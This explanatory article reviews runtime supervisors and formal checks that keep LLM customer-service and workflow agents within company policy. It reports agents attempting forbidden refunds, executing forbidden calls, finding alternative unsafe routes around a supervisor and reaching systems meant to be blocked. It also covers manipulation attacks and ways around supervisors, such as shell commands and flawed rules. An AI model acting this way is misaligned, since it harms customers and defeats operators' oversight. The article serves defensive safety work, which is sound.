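When the plant is a moving car, it needs a new command in every cycle, and the supervisor needs equations of motion to predict the result. A customer database needs neither, because its contents stay the same until some program changes them. The supervisor can read the current state exactly, and refusing a call leaves that state unchanged. For most rules, refusal can therefore replace the fallback controller.

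But the supervisor can rarely tell from the call alone whether it is permissible. The same refund call is legitimate if the customer owns the order and fraudulent if someone else does, so the supervisor also needs the session history and the stored data. It must also block a bad call before it runs, because no later command can unsend an email or reliably get money back from a fraudster. The car's supervisor, by contrast, can accept a poor command as long as the fallback controller can still recover.

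### One refund request

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses rules from τ-bench, a benchmark in which simulated customers ask an agent for help. One retail rule says the agent must confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. Another says refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account.

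Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, keeps a trace of the admitted calls. Each entry contains the tool, its arguments, the database values that the supervisor read just before the call, and the result. Slightly simplified, their identity rule for opening an order o is

∀t: opens(t, o) → ∃t′ < t: lookup(t′) ∧ result(t′) = owner(o)

In words, whenever a call opens order o, some earlier call must have looked up a customer by email and found the owner of o. With both rules in force, a run could go like this:

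| Step | Proposed call | What the supervisor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the order | The trace contains no identity check | Refused |
| 2 | Look up the customer by email | No rule restricts this call | Admitted, result added to the trace |
| 3 | Open the order | The earlier result matches the order's owner in the database | Admitted |
| 4 | Refund to PayPal | The database lists a credit card for this order | Refused |
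| 5 | Refund to the credit card | The payment method matches | Admitted |

In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund when only its written instructions forbade it. With Agent-C in place, the model declined the refund and passed the case to a human employee.

If the supervisor counted the refused call in step 1 as a permanent violation, it would also refuse steps 2 to 5, although the agent had done no harm. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) therefore separates attempts from completed effects. A refused attempt stays in the log for later inspection, but the supervisor bases its decision about the next call on completed effects.

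In step 5, if the connection fails just after the refund call goes out, nobody knows whether the customer has the money, and a second attempt could pay twice. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor of the same name that records each admitted call before the tool runs. The supervisor keeps that record while the outcome is unknown, so an operation that may happen only once can't run again.

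### Checks before deployment

Many agents follow a workflow that a developer has defined as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as a model call, a tool call or a human approval, and the arrows show which step may come next. A program can search this graph without running the agent.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts such graphs automatically from four common agent frameworks, so developers don't have to write a model by hand. The tool runs six structural checks. In one example, the developer of an email agent forgot to connect the drafting step for normal-priority emails to the sending step, so those emails are silently dropped. The tool reports the path that leads to the dead end.

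To check that a person approves every refund, the tool deletes all human-approval steps from the workflow graph and looks for a path from the start to the refund step. If it finds one, some route avoids approval. For rules about the order of steps, it represents each rule as a small state machine and searches every reachable combination of workflow step and machine state.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written to include typical mistakes. Five had structural defects and ten had no human approval step. They say these rates show what the tool can detect, not how common the defects are in practice. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 nodes.

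Getting the graph right is harder. In one framework, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would misclassify a step called "manager_approval" as a model call and raise a false alarm. Worse, a model call with "human" in its name could pass as an approval. Xavier and colleagues plan to use the framework's own markers for pauses instead. The method is also of little use if the agent may pick any tool at any time, because the graph then rules out almost nothing.

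When several agents work at once, they can also block each other. For instance, one agent may lock a customer's order and wait for the payment record while another holds the payment record and waits for the order. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a protocol for the agents that lists their locks, their message channels and each agent's steps. A program translates the protocol into TLA+, and the model checker TLC searches it for deadlocks and similar faults. Where an agent has to make a judgement, such as whether to approve a draft or request changes, the protocol allows both outcomes, so the search covers both. If TLC finds a fault, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the protocol.

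On 48 tasks, 62.5% of the protocols passed the first time, and none needed more than four repairs. When the agents then carried out the tasks, 31.1% of runs with unverified protocols ended in a deadlock or an endless loop, compared with 14.1% of runs with verified ones.

The remaining failures occurred even though TLC had found no deadlocks in the verified protocols, within set limits on the message queues. Xia and colleagues did not check for endless loops. Their supervisor refuses messages and locks that the protocol doesn't declare, but it does not enforce the order of the steps. That order appears only in each agent's instructions, and agents sometimes departed from it. Xia and colleagues suggest having the supervisor track each agent's place in the protocol so that it can enforce the order.

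### Checks on every call

Agent-C checks each call while the model is still generating its output. It translates the rules and the trace into a logical formula, and a solver determines whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy every rule. A call that opens an order without a prior identity check fails immediately, because no later call can repair the violation. If a rule requires every opened file to be closed later, the solver allows the call that opens a file, and the obligation to close it remains pending.

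If a call fails the check, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can regenerate from the start of the tool's name. Companies that host their own models don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so for those models Agent-C has to resend the whole request. The same call on the same data always gets the same result, so retries don't raise the risk of a wrong acceptance the way retries do with noisy sensors.

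Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the rules so far, it still satisfies them after adding a call that Agent-C returns. Their theorem about whole sessions covers sessions that end without open obligations. If the model stops with a file still open, Agent-C can only mark the session as an error, because it has no fallback controller to close the file.

On τ-bench, Agent-C raised policy compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the theorem, so the change in task completion is more informative: it rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. A task counts as complete only if the agent also followed the policies, so part of the gain may come from runs that would otherwise have reached the goal by breaking a rule.

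LeanGuard checks finished calls instead. Its rules are programs in Lean, a language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks. A call is admitted under the following condition:

allow ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurs)

If an order has no refund record, a carelessly written program could treat the order as not yet refunded. LeanGuard treats the missing record as an error and blocks the call.

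Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every possible history, the code that evaluates the rules agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. The computer checks this proof once, when the engineer builds the policy, so the running system doesn't have to prove anything.

They tested five small and mid-sized models on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Without a supervisor, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed stored data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, the agents executed none, which again follows from the design. This count excludes calls that only read data, although reading another customer's order is also a violation.

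### Separating the agent's faults from its environment's

An agent may issue a forbidden refund through its own error or because the service that approves refunds failed to supply a valid limit. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use assume-guarantee contracts to distinguish the two cases. For example, a contract could assume that the approval service supplies a valid limit and guarantee that the agent refunds no more than that limit.

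ContrAgent runs one small state machine for the assumption and another for the guarantee. If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes $50, the guarantee fails and ContrAgent blocks the call. If the assumption has permanently failed, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the environment rather than the agent. The same program can also check recorded traces. In theory, on a complete trace that meets the assumption, it finds a violation of a safety property exactly when the live version would have. Progress properties, such as sending a confirmation after each refund, need a further check at the end of the session.

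Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with other safeguards in seven customer-service settings, with 40 tasks in each. The company's written procedure allowed some tasks but not others. The agent without a safeguard did not receive the procedure.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
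| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model as the agent, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's completion rate fell to 68%, because the rules don't make a weak model more capable.

### Errors in the rules

None of these proofs can show that the rules express what the company wants. The refund policy says that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues' formal version accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check whose card it is, so unless the refund tool does, an attacker could divert the money to their own card. Sankar and colleagues open with a similar attack, which LeanGuard blocks because its rule requires the card to be on the customer's account.

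One of Agentproof's sample policies has a comparable flaw. It is meant to ensure that someone approves each software deployment, but its formula requires the approval to come after the deployment, so an agent could deploy without prior approval and still comply.

Rules can also be missing. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on 5,435 recorded runs that a benchmark had labelled unsafe, and it flagged about 75% of them. They attributed the misses to gaps in the contracts, because correcting the most influential measurement raised the share flagged by only 0.3 percentage points.

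Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and developers increasingly use language models to translate them into formal rules. Kamath and colleagues report that leading models can do this for Agent-C. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures may not apply to Agent-C, which uses a different language, but an incorrect rule can look as convincing as a correct one.

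LeanGuard and ContrAgent have people review the rules. ContrAgent also translates each formula back into ordinary language for the reviewer. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not catch mistakes in this step and that their guarantee is relative to the reviewed rules.

### False or outdated data

In the refund example, the identity check succeeds for anyone who knows the customer's email address. The supervisor would enforce the rule correctly and still let an impostor through. The trace would show a verified customer, so a later audit against the same rule would find nothing wrong.

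Data can also change between the check and the call. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other program modifies the tools' data. If an employee refunds the same order from another screen after the check but before the call, the supervisor's decision is based on an outdated record.

Ferrando points out that a language model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval. LeanGuard therefore ignores such statements and requires a confirmation from a trusted screen. Each confirmation applies to one exact call and one version of the data, and works only once. In the experiments, however, another language model stood in for this screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations. Sankar and colleagues state that the proof does not cover turning a conversation into a record of consent.

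### Tasks that stay unfinished

Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a supervisor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers note that nobody has replicated the study.

The systems above did much better, though their tests differ too much for a direct comparison. With LeanGuard, task success on τ²-bench fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent was told only that its call had not run. When LeanGuard also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, a drop from the original 72.7% that could be due to chance. The average includes a larger drop of 7.9 percentage points in retail. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls, which may account for some of that drop.

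Hints also made agents repeat blocked calls less often. One model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions without hints, and 144 for 104 actions with them. Even so, agents later carried out only 9.1% of refused actions legitimately. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for a small correction to a refused call and proves that the rules allow the corrected call. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values, mostly by redirecting the refund to the original payment method. They have run it only on recorded refusals, so its effect on task success is unknown.

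In a second test, attackers tried to manipulate the agents. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues explain that they had let the agents read data but not change it, so the agents could not make bookings or trades. In telecoms, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, the completion rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

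In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, for example a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. A supervisor that checks only tool calls can't prevent such replies.

### Calls the supervisor never sees

Ferrando gives an induction proof, similar to the one for the car, that a supervisor prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

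- The no-bypass condition holds.
- The supervisor finishes with one call before it checks the next. Otherwise, two refund calls could each pass a check that no refund has been paid yet.
- The supervisor rejects every unsafe call.
- A rejection stops the call, and so does a failure of the supervisor, such as a time-out.

In 2026 tests, agents reached systems that their environment was meant to block, so the no-bypass condition needs its own evidence in each deployment. Engineers have to establish which passwords, network connections and programs the agent can use, and whether any of them gives it access to the data without going through the supervisor.

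General-purpose tools make this difficult. A shell, which runs any command the agent types, can start another program that contacts the database directly. LeanGuard refuses calls whose effects it can't determine, and in the attack tests it refused 5,792 of them, almost half of which were shell commands. Refusing these calls blocks that route to the database, but it would leave a coding agent with few usable tools.
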